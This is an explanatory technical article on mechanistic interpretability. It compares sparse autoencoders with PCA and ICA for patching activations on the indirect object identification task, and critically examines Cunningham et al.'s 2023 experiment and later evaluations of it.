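# Sparse autoencoders, PCA and ICA on the indirect object identification task

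## The indirect-object task and three ways of splitting up activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes the next word from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent, and they often begin by splitting an activation into parts they can study one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a split from data. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are older statistical methods that can also split activations.

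In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs with both PCA and ICA. On a sentence-completion task called indirect object identification (IOI), they reported that editing a few SAE features changed a model's prediction more than editing the same number of principal components. The IOI experiment did not include ICA, which they used only in a separate comparison of feature interpretability on a smaller model.

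### The task and its known circuit

In the 2023 paper's example, the model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". The correct answer is the indirect object, whose name appears once in the text, rather than the subject, Alice, whose name appears twice.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) sets out the practical advantages of this artificial task. The answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), which makes scoring easy, and the sentences come from templates whose names, places and objects researchers can vary. Researchers can also compare their results with earlier work. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Across 100,000 test sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability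 than the subject 99.3% of the time, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

Wang and colleagues attributed most of the model's behavior on this task to 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another's. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes a final group of heads attend less to the repeated name. This final group copies the remaining name to the output.

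When everything outside this circuit was replaced by average values, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. The circuit is still an incomplete explanation. Knocking out the heads that copy the name reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

Researchers can therefore check a new method on IOI against a fairly detailed account, at least in GPT-2 Small. Cunningham and colleagues used a different family of models, Pythia, and the circuit may not carry over intact. Wang and colleagues' first look at the larger GPT-2 Medium suggested more complicated behaviour. For the 2023 experiment, the circuit is a guide to the kind of mechanism one might expect, but not a definitive standard for checking the results.

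### The residual stream and activation patching

The 2023 experiment edits a model's residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum of the token's initial representation and each layer's output. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own. The vector has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

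Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. So there is no strong reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which part of an activation matters for a behaviour. They replace part of the model's internal state on one input with its value on another and measure the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting a chosen activation with its saved value. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which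 landmark the sentence names. Setting the activation to zero would be a less specific test, because it would also remove any information the activation holds about the sentence's language or the kind of fact it calls for.

What a patch can reveal depends on the choice of the second sentence, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe the options for IOI. Changing a name while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the name. Switching who gives and who receives also tests for information about the indirect object's position. Cunningham and colleagues changed the name. The base sentence, which they edit, has Bob as the indirect object, and the target sentence, whose predictions the edit should reproduce, has Vanessa. The comparison cancels out whatever the two sentences share, including the repetition of Alice, so the experiment shows where the model represents the name but reveals much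 less about the heads that detect repetition.

Overwriting the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token, would reproduce the predictions for the target sentence, because the later layers have no other input. A patch is informative when it changes only part of the vector, so the researcher has to decide how to divide the vector into parts.

### Why neurons are poor parts, and the superposition hypothesis

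The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual units of a network's layers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, along non-orthogonal directions. A feature here is a direction in activation space, together with a number for how strongly it is present in a given activation. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with n. Features along these directions interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active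 too. If most features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

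That is good evidence that superposition can happen, but weaker evidence about large models. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition either, since they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

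The idea that every feature is one direction also now looks too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of interpretable features with more complicated geometry, but still treats sparse methods as useful for finding local structure.

### PCA, ICA and the sparse autoencoder

All three methods describe an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, which is the method's full set of feature directions. They differ in how many directions they allow and in the criteria they use to choose them.

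| | PCA | ICA | SAE (2023 design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions in d dimensions | At most d | At most d in the standard form | R × d, where the researcher sets R |
| Angles between directions | All right angles | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Criterion | Most variance | Least like a normal distribution | Accurate rebuilding from few active features |
| Weights on a typical activation | Nearly all non-zero | Nearly all non-zero | Mostly zero, never negative |

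PCA first finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the previous ones, until it runs out of dimensions. These directions, called principal components, are ordered from most variance to least, and the full set reconstructs every activation exactly.

ICA assumes that the data are a mixture, x = As, where s contains statistically independent sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) explains why the sources must not follow a normal distribution. Most algorithms first "whiten" the data, transforming them so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance; PCA can do this step. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so correlations alone cannot identify the right axes. ICA chooses the rotation that makes the components' distributions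 as far from normal as possible. The standard theory assumes that A is square, which limits ICA to as many components as there are dimensions, though variants relax this.

The criterion suits language-model features. A direction that picks up small contributions from many unrelated features will have roughly normally distributed values, because sums of many independent terms tend to be normally distributed. A direction that matches one rare feature will have values near zero most of the time and occasionally a large one. Cunningham and colleagues give this as the reason ICA did best among the alternatives in their interpretability comparison. ICA was slow to converge, so they fitted it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations, while they fitted PCA on as much data as the SAEs.

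The SAE in the 2023 paper has one hidden layer. For an activation x it computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one feature direction. Multiplying M by the activation x measures how far x extends along each direction, b adds a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, leaving the feature strengths c. In practice the offsets came out negative, so a feature stays at zero unless x extends far enough along its direction. The second line multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The reconstruction error is the difference between x and x̂.

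Both lines use the same matrix, an arrangement known as tied weights. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it, and because this halves the memory the SAE needs. Later SAEs often learn two separate matrices.

Training adjusts M and b to minimise

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖₂² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant α, and it penalises the SAE for using many features at once. Each row of M must have length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

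The researcher sets two numbers, α and R. A higher α gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction, and at α = 0 there is no pressure towards sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best value of α, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations. R is the size of the dictionary relative to the model's dimensions. With R = 2, an SAE on Pythia-410M has 2,048 directions, while PCA has at most 1,024. R can also be one or less, so an SAE need not have more directions than PCA.

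There was some reason to hope that this simple recipe would find real features. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge built artificial activations from known features and found that an autoencoder with the same kind of penalty could recover them. The nonlinear step matters because a purely linear readout needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

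### Why superposition would favour the SAE

Suppose the residual stream at some token is a sum of a few active features out of many thousands, one of which stands for "Bob". Replacing Bob with Vanessa then sets the Bob feature to zero and activates the Vanessa feature. If the SAE's dictionary contains both directions, editing those two features reproduces the whole change.

PCA can describe the same change exactly, but probably only by spreading it over many components. Any one name is rare in ordinary text and adds little to the total variance, so PCA is unlikely to give it an axis. In the extreme case, where the change's direction is unrelated to the principal axes of a 1,024-dimensional space, the ten components that capture the largest shares of it would together hold only about 8% of its squared length. Someone patching one component at a time would need hundreds of them to transfer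 most of the change.

A name could plausibly take up so little room. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) described activations in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit as an average plus three vectors: one for the indirect object's name, one for the subject's name and one for the order of the two. These sums preserved the information the model needed for the task. But Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors by averaging over sentences whose names they already knew, whereas an SAE trains on general text without those labels. Its loss rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, which might lead it to divide one name among several features or combine several names in one.

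PCA could spread a name over many components even in a model without superposition, so such a result would not show that the model uses superposition. If the model had no more features than dimensions, all at right angles and with equal variance, PCA could not distinguish the true axes from any rotation of them. An SAE could beat PCA there simply because it favours rarely active features. A comparison with ICA would be more informative on this point, because ICA also favours such features and its main limitation is how many directions it can have.

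## The patching experiment and what it found

The 2023 experiment grew out of work that had succeeded on artificial data but was inconclusive on a real model. In Conjecture's interim report, an autoencoder recovered the known features over almost a tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and with dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true set. The results on activations from a small six-layer language model looked so different that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wanted further experiments to explain them. They published early so that others could start on the problem. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial-data experiments with public code, because Conjecture's code was proprietary.

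Sharkey then joined Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben in applying SAEs to the Pythia models. Three of the five were affiliated with EleutherAI, the research group that created Pythia, and the team discussed the work on EleutherAI's Discord server. They posted the first version of their paper on 15 September 2023 and the third and last on 4 October, by which time they had reframed the IOI experiment. They published the paper at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference, with the same claim about the IOI task in the abstract.

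### The procedure

In the third version, the procedure for one pair of sentences has four steps:

1. Run the model on the target sentence, where Vanessa is the indirect object. Save its predictions, and save the strength of every feature at every token in one chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base sentence, where Bob is the indirect object, as far as the same layer. Compute the feature strengths there too.
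3. Choose a set of features, F. At every token, change the strengths of those features from their base values to their target values.
4. Let the remaining layers run on the edited activations, and compare the resulting predictions with those from step 1.

The edit in step 3 follows a short formula. At each token, the patched activation is

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

where the sum runs over the features j in F. Here x is the activation on the base sentence, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ is that feature's strength on the base sentence, and c̄ⱼ is its strength at the same token of the target sentence. If a "Bob" feature has strength 3 on the base sentence and 0 on the target, patching it subtracts three units of its direction. For PCA, the principal components replace the feature directions, and the activation's weights on them replace the strengths.

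Both names must have the same number of tokens so that the two sentences line up. In Pythia models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations for "Then, Alice and" are identical in both runs and the patch does nothing there. The edit starts at the changed name and can affect every token after it. The paper counts one direction edited at all of these positions as one patched feature.

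The formula adds a correction to the original activation and doesn't replace it with the SAE's reconstruction. Anything that the SAE fails to capture about the base sentence therefore stays in place. Let e be the reconstruction error on the base sentence, and let a bar again mark the target sentence. If F contains every feature in the dictionary, the formula reduces to

x′ = x̄ + (e − ē)

The patched activation equals the target activation plus the difference between the two reconstruction errors. Errors that the sentences share cancel out, leaving those specific to Bob or Vanessa. A full set of principal components has no reconstruction error, so patching all of them exactly reproduces the target activation.

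### Measuring the distance to the target

Cunningham and colleagues scored each patch by the KL divergence of the patched model's predictions from those on the target sentence:

D = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the model's vocabulary, p(t) is the patched model's probability for that token, and q(t) is the model's probability for it on the target sentence. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This is a stricter test than checking whether the patched model assigns a higher probability to Vanessa than to Bob, because the patch must also reproduce the probabilities of words such as "the" and "her".

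The measure is especially sensitive to probability left on the old name, so a patch that raises the new name's probability without fully suppressing the old one's will score poorly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the new name, Vanessa, 50% and the old name, Bob, 1% on the target sentence, while the patched model gives Vanessa 40% and Bob 11% and agrees on everything else. The divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.11 ln(0.11/0.01), or about 0.17. With the two distributions exchanged, it would be about 0.09.

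### Choosing which features to patch

A dictionary of 2,048 features allows far too many combinations to try them all, so Cunningham and colleagues used an existing algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), to decide which features to patch first.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm designed to find which connections between model components matter for a task. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It temporarily overwrites one connection with its value on a different input and checks how much the KL divergence rises. If the rise is smaller than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently and moves on to the next. On a task about completing dates, it kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, all of which earlier researchers had identified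 by hand.

The SAE version is simpler because all the features lie in a single layer and none feeds into another. Cunningham and colleagues treated each feature as contributing independently to the KL divergence, averaged over 50 IOI examples. They ranked the features by this contribution, took the first k as the set F, and plotted the divergence as k increased.

They ranked the features separately for each method using ACDC, so the PCA components most useful for this task could be patched first. Patching them in order of variance would probably have put PCA at an unfair disadvantage.

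The ranking still only approximates the best set of features, because the effect of removing Bob may depend on whether the patch has already added Vanessa. Cunningham and colleagues say only that each further patch "usually" lowers the divergence. The order in which ACDC tests components can also change the results, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case.

The same ranking also has to work for all 50 examples. A feature that represents only "Vanessa" would help only with sentences about Vanessa, so a varied set of names would favour features that several names share, or would require more patches. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many different names their examples contained, or mention checking the ranking on a second set of sentences.

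### Results at layer 11

The main comparison used layer 11 of Pythia-410M, about halfway through the model's 24 layers (numbered from 0). Cunningham and colleagues trained the dictionaries on about 7 million activations, towards the lower end of their usual range of 5 to 50 million. These came from the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The training did not emphasise IOI or any other task, so an SAE could not learn directions specially suited to the test sentences, although the ranking could select for such directions afterwards.

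The experiment compared the SAEs with PCA and with an autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty (α = 0). It did not include ICA or Pythia-70M. The abstract's claim that SAEs locate the relevant features "to a finer degree than previous decompositions" therefore rests on a comparison with only one established method, PCA.

Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features reached a given KL divergence with fewer patches than principal components. They published the results as curves, without a table or a ratio in the text, so the finding is best read as a difference in the shape of the curves. All the curves start at the same point, because every method leaves the base sentence's predictions unchanged when no features are patched, but the SAE curves then fall faster.

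The SAEs also needed a smaller total edit to reach the same divergence. A method could need fewer patches by making a larger change with each one, and measuring the total size of the edit removes that advantage.

The autoencoder with α = 0 showed no such gain over PCA. It has the same basic design as the SAEs, including the ReLU and the freedom to learn directions that are not at right angles, so its failure is good evidence that these properties are not enough and that the sparsity penalty matters. The control does not show that the penalty led the SAE to directions the model uses, since sparsity might shorten the list of patches for other reasons.

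Sparser dictionaries, trained with a higher α, reconstruct activations less accurately, so their curves levelled off at a higher KL divergence. Further patches could not bring them closer to the target, because patching dictionary features leaves the difference in reconstruction errors, e − ē, in place. PCA has no such limit, so an SAE curve that starts ahead of PCA's and levels off above zero must eventually cross it. SAEs therefore need fewer patches for a large but approximate shift in the predictions, while PCA is better for an exact match but needs many more patches.

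A separate measurement suggests that the lost information can be substantial. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of the smaller Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. The IOI patches disrupt the activations less because they keep the base sentence's reconstruction error, so this increase can't be converted into a minimum KL divergence at layer 11.

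Cunningham and colleagues based their written conclusions on layer 11. They repeated the IOI procedure at layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23 and plotted those results in an appendix, but did not discuss them. They expected the result to extend to similar tasks because they had trained the dictionaries on general text, but said that confirming this needed more work. Their case studies of individual features cover other things, such as apostrophes and closing parentheses. They did not report what the top-ranked IOI features respond to, so the paper doesn't establish that there are separate features for names such as "Bob" and "Vanessa".

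### A worked example

A made-up example shows how both the faster fall and the floor can arise. Suppose that changing Bob to Vanessa alters the activation at one token by a vector with squared length 2. In the SAE's dictionary, this change involves two orthogonal features. The Bob feature falls from 1 to 0, and the Vanessa feature rises from 0 to 1. In PCA, the same change is spread evenly over eight components, each of which changes by 0.5. The squared changes add up to 2 in both cases, since 2 × 1² = 2 and 8 × 0.5² = 2.

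Two SAE patches complete the whole change. Two PCA patches complete 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 of the squared length, which is a quarter.

Now suppose the SAE captures only 0.9 of each feature's strength. Patching the Bob feature leaves 0.1 of Bob behind, and patching the Vanessa feature adds 0.1 too little of Vanessa. The remaining squared length is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, or 1% of the original, and patching other features doesn't change it.

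| Features patched | Left with PCA | Left with a perfect SAE | Left with an SAE that captures 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The imperfect SAE is far ahead after two patches and still ahead after seven. At eight, PCA overtakes it.

The sparsity penalty can cause this kind of underestimate. If an activation consists of a single feature at strength 1 and the SAE assigns it strength c, the training loss is (1 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, the best value of c is 0.9. Doubling α to 0.4 lowers it to 0.8 and raises the share of the change left over from 1% to 4%. A higher α can therefore raise the floor. A real SAE may also lack a direction for some of what changes between the sentences, which would raise the floor further.

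The example does not reproduce the finding about edit size. One SAE patch makes an edit of squared length 1 and leaves a change of squared length 1 remaining, and so do four PCA patches together. If the predictions depended only on how much of the change remained, the two methods would have the same KL divergence at a given edit size. In the real experiment, the SAEs also did better on this comparison, so making the same change with fewer patches cannot fully explain their advantage. Presumably some parts of the difference between the two activations affect the prediction more than others, and the top-ranked SAE features contained more of the influential parts.

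### The first version of the experiment

In the version they posted on 15 September, Cunningham and colleagues ran the edit in the opposite direction. They started with a corrupted sentence and patched in features from the original one to restore the model's normal behaviour. When they announced that version online, they already reported that SAE features did this more precisely than PCA, and that the edits became more fine-grained as the dictionaries became sparser. They had also noticed that the SAEs, unlike PCA, had a minimum KL divergence above zero.

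The purpose of the edit changed between the versions, though the algebra hardly did. In both, the edit starts from the activation on one sentence and moves selected features to their values on another. During the revision, a co-author explained in an online comment that the team was reframing the section around model steering and activation editing. They had found that editing a few relevant features could switch the model's prediction from one token to a counterfactual one.

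The first version measured how well a set of features could restore the model's usual answer, while the final version measures how few features, and how small an edit, are needed to push the model towards a different answer. The final version's abstract, however, describes the selected features as "causally responsible for counterfactual behaviour", which is a stronger claim than saying that editing them produces that behaviour efficiently.

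## Whether fewer patches mean better localization

To conclude from the efficiency of the edits that the edited features are responsible for the model's normal behaviour, one has to accept four premises:

1. A patch that moves the output acts on directions the model uses.
2. A dictionary that needs fewer patches localizes the behaviour more tightly.
3. The sparsity penalty causes the SAE's advantage.
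4. Tighter localization means that the features are closer to the model's own units.

The 2023 experiment supports the premise about sparsity fairly well. It gives much less reason to believe the one about the model's own units.

### Whether a successful patch acts on directions the model uses

Changing an activation along some direction can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen and calls it an interpretability illusion.

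Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. Given a number x, it sets the units to (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x and the signal travels through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, because its weight is 0. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

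Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5, even though it leaves the third unit, which normally carries the signal, unchanged. The two activations differ along this diagonal only because of the first unit, but the patch changes both units, giving (3, 2, 1). The second unit, which was 0 in both runs, is now 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

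Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a similar effect on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They looked for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. To find it, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. Patching in the opposite order should push the model towards the repeated name. They tried this in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the right name that each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

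| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Many such parts are possible because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. In the residual stream, they counted a part as disconnected if the main name-copying heads could not read it, and removing that part made little difference.

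Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that these directions simply reflect the network's geometry. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation can have a disconnected part. They applied the same check to the toy network's third unit, which both sides regard as genuine. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

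That calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as in the original definition of a patch, moves the output all the way to 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading diagonal then passes too, because only one line in the hidden space affects the network's single output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check is a good one.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's prediction to the repeated name in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues thought the shift in log-odds was still significant, since several components usually contribute to the same task and three shifts of that size would change the prediction. When Wu and colleagues reran the experiment, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, close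 to the original 4.2% and 74.8%. The two groups agree on the measurements but disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP means.

The problem should be less severe for the 2023 SAEs. DAS searches for a direction that has the desired effect, whereas SAEs and PCA fix their directions without using the output. The ranking then selects among those fixed directions by their effect. The 2023 experiment also used the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches because the signal cannot bypass a patch there.

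Neither point rules the problem out, because an SAE direction could still combine a part that differs between the sentences with a part that normally stays constant but affects the output when changed. Besides patching their residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues showed that it closely matched the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention was most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78), and they traced which earlier heads wrote to it. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable checks on their IOI features.

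*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a more general limit, which is that data on how activations vary with behaviour cannot, in general, determine the effect of pushing an activation in a direction in which it doesn't naturally vary. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the SAE feature ranked first by association with the answer hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

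Cunningham and colleagues avoided this mistake by ranking features according to the measured effects of patching them. Those measurements are good evidence of what the edits do, but weaker evidence of what the features do in the unedited model.

### What a count of patches measures

A dictionary can need few patches just because it is large. In their 2025 evaluation of SAEs, Makelov and colleagues imagine an extreme case, with a separate feature for every combination of indirect object, subject and name order. Their dataset has 216 names, so the dictionary would have 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 features, and a single active feature would describe each sentence. Swapping the feature for "Bob, Alice, Bob second" with the one for "Vanessa, Alice, Vanessa second" would change the indirect object from Bob to Vanessa. The edit would take only one swap, even though the dictionary hasn't separated the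 indirect object from the subject or name order.

The 2023 procedure partly protects against this because it uses one ranking for all 50 examples. Each feature in the extreme dictionary helps with only one combination, so 50 sentence pairs with no combinations in common would need 100 patches. The protection is weaker if the same names recur across examples.

Measuring the size of the edit is a further safeguard, but the net change to the activation doesn't distinguish a dictionary with a separate Bob feature from the extreme dictionary. Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, for the indirect object (Bob), the subject and the order. The first dictionary removes the Bob vector and adds a perpendicular unit vector for Vanessa. The extreme dictionary removes all three vectors, then adds back the same subject and order along with Vanessa. The net change has a squared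 length of 2 in both cases.

Makelov and colleagues therefore measure how much of the original description an edit removes. For a feature with strength fᵢ and direction uᵢ, they define its weight as

wᵢ = fᵢuᵢ · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

where â is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation and b is a constant offset that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The weights of all the active features sum to one. In the example, the edit with a separate Bob feature removes a weight of ⅓, while the extreme dictionary's edit removes a weight of 1, meaning that it has overwritten everything.

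If Cunningham and colleagues measured edit size as the length of the net change, their result doesn't show that the edits preserved other information. To test this directly, one could train simple classifiers to predict the subject and the order of the names from the activations, then check whether they remain accurate after an edit changes the indirect object. Makelov and colleagues used such classifiers in 2025.

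Cunningham and colleagues describe no held-out prompts for testing the ranking, so overfitting is another concern. Some features will look useful on any 50 sentences partly by chance, and a larger dictionary has more features that could do so. When Makelov and colleagues trained directions with DAS, they tested them on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that overfitting was a concern if the training sentences used only a few names.

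Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap between SAEs and PCA, because the non-sparse dictionary went through the same selection and did no better than PCA. Checking the results on a second set of sentences would still have been easy and useful.

The count can also be unfair to SAEs. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on IOI sentences often split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. These features had no clear meaning, and each was active on a small, mostly separate set of sentences. The same splitting occurred with artificial data drawn from two clouds of points, where an SAE with 1,000 features could reach a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cloud. The number of patches therefore depends on how the training objective divides up information as well as on how the model represents it.

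### What the sparsity penalty contributes

The non-sparse control (α = 0) failed, so the sparsity penalty very likely caused the improvement, though it is less clear how.

The control is a fairly weak rival, because without the penalty, training has little reason to prefer one set of directions to another. Suppose the dictionary is twice as large as the activation space and contains any full set of perpendicular directions together with their opposites. For each direction u,

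ReLU(u · x)u + ReLU(−u · x)(−u) = (u · x)u

Whichever sign u · x has, one of the two terms is zero and the other is the part of x along u. Adding up all the pairs rebuilds x perfectly for every rotation of the directions. An SAE with no penalty could therefore reach zero loss with axes unrelated to how the model works.

Sparsity alone could also shorten the list of patches. If 20 features are active at a token in each of two sentences, at most 40 features can differ there. With PCA, nearly all 1,024 components will differ. A sparse dictionary that reconstructs the activations reasonably well would have this advantage even if its directions were not the ones the model uses.

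A more informative control would keep the sparsity but remove the learned directions. Makelov and colleagues ran one on GPT-2 Small, freezing the SAE's output directions at their random starting values while training the rest. Edits with these SAEs were significantly less accurate than edits with ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the learned directions matter too, although random directions probably also make the reconstructions worse, which would itself hurt the edits. Makelov and colleagues trained their SAEs on IOI sentences, unlike Cunningham and colleagues.

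### Whether the features match the model's own units

Comparing SAE features with PCA can't settle whether they are the model's own units, because they could beat PCA and still be far from those units. Makelov and colleagues set a more demanding standard by using their label-based vectors for names and order as a dictionary. Each vector is the average activation over sentences that share an indirect object, a subject or an order, minus the average over all sentences. They computed the vectors on 20,000 sentences and checked them on another 5,000.

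These supervised features set a benchmark for SAE edits. To change John to Mary, one subtracts the John feature and adds the Mary feature. For a fair comparison, the main test also limited SAE edits to two features. A greedy algorithm picked the features that brought the activation closest to its value on the target sentence, because finding the best combination is computationally intractable in general. Another version of the test picked features by how well they matched the name or order being changed.

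Makelov and colleagues edited groups of attention heads that do the same job in the IOI circuit, because editing a single head often has too little effect. They compared the accuracy of the edits with their magnitude. Accuracy is the share of edits that make the model predict the same next token as it does with the real activations from the target sentence. Magnitude is the total weight of the features removed. Good edits have high accuracy and low magnitude.

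Makelov and colleagues tested standard SAEs, with the same kind of sparsity penalty as in 2023, and two newer designs. A gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. A top-k SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. They set k to 3 to match the number of features that the supervised dictionary uses for each activation.

| SAE design | Training text | Result compared with supervised features |
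|---|---|---|
| Top-k | IOI sentences | Competitive |
| Gated | IOI sentences | Competitive, but generally behind top-k |
| Standard | IOI sentences | Markedly worse; changing four or six features helped only slightly |
| Standard | General web text | Worse still; even 32 changes sometimes failed |

The results for the newer designs are encouraging because these SAEs were trained without labels for which name was which. But they were trained only on IOI sentences, which removes much of the difficulty of finding the relevant features in ordinary text. The researchers also chose SAEs for editing more carefully after the first standard ones did poorly, so part of the improvement may come from better selection and training.

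The SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues most resemble those in the bottom row in design and training text. That makes it hard to treat the 2023 result as evidence that such SAEs find the model's own units. The bottom row doesn't contradict the 2023 result, though, because an SAE can beat PCA and still fall well short of features built from labels.

Some differences could also have helped the 2023 SAEs. They worked on the residual stream of a larger model, whereas Makelov and colleagues used the much smaller activation vectors inside individual attention heads. In many of Makelov and colleagues' general-text SAEs, between 20% and 90% of the features were almost never active. Cunningham and colleagues also selected features by their effect on the output, a more direct criterion than closeness to the target activation.

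A smaller experiment in the 2025 paper is closer to the 2023 setting in that it used the residual stream and SAEs trained on general text from the model's own training set. The model had four layers and 33 million parameters, and was trained on simple children's stories. The prompts described a child who loved an animal and a sport, and ended with "really loved both". Supervised edits to the animal or the sport worked almost as well as patching in the whole activation. Changing two to eight features of a top-k SAE did not reproduce the full effect of these edits. The task was different, but the shortfall suggests that the poor results from general-text SAEs on IOI were not due only to the use of attention heads or the older SAE design.

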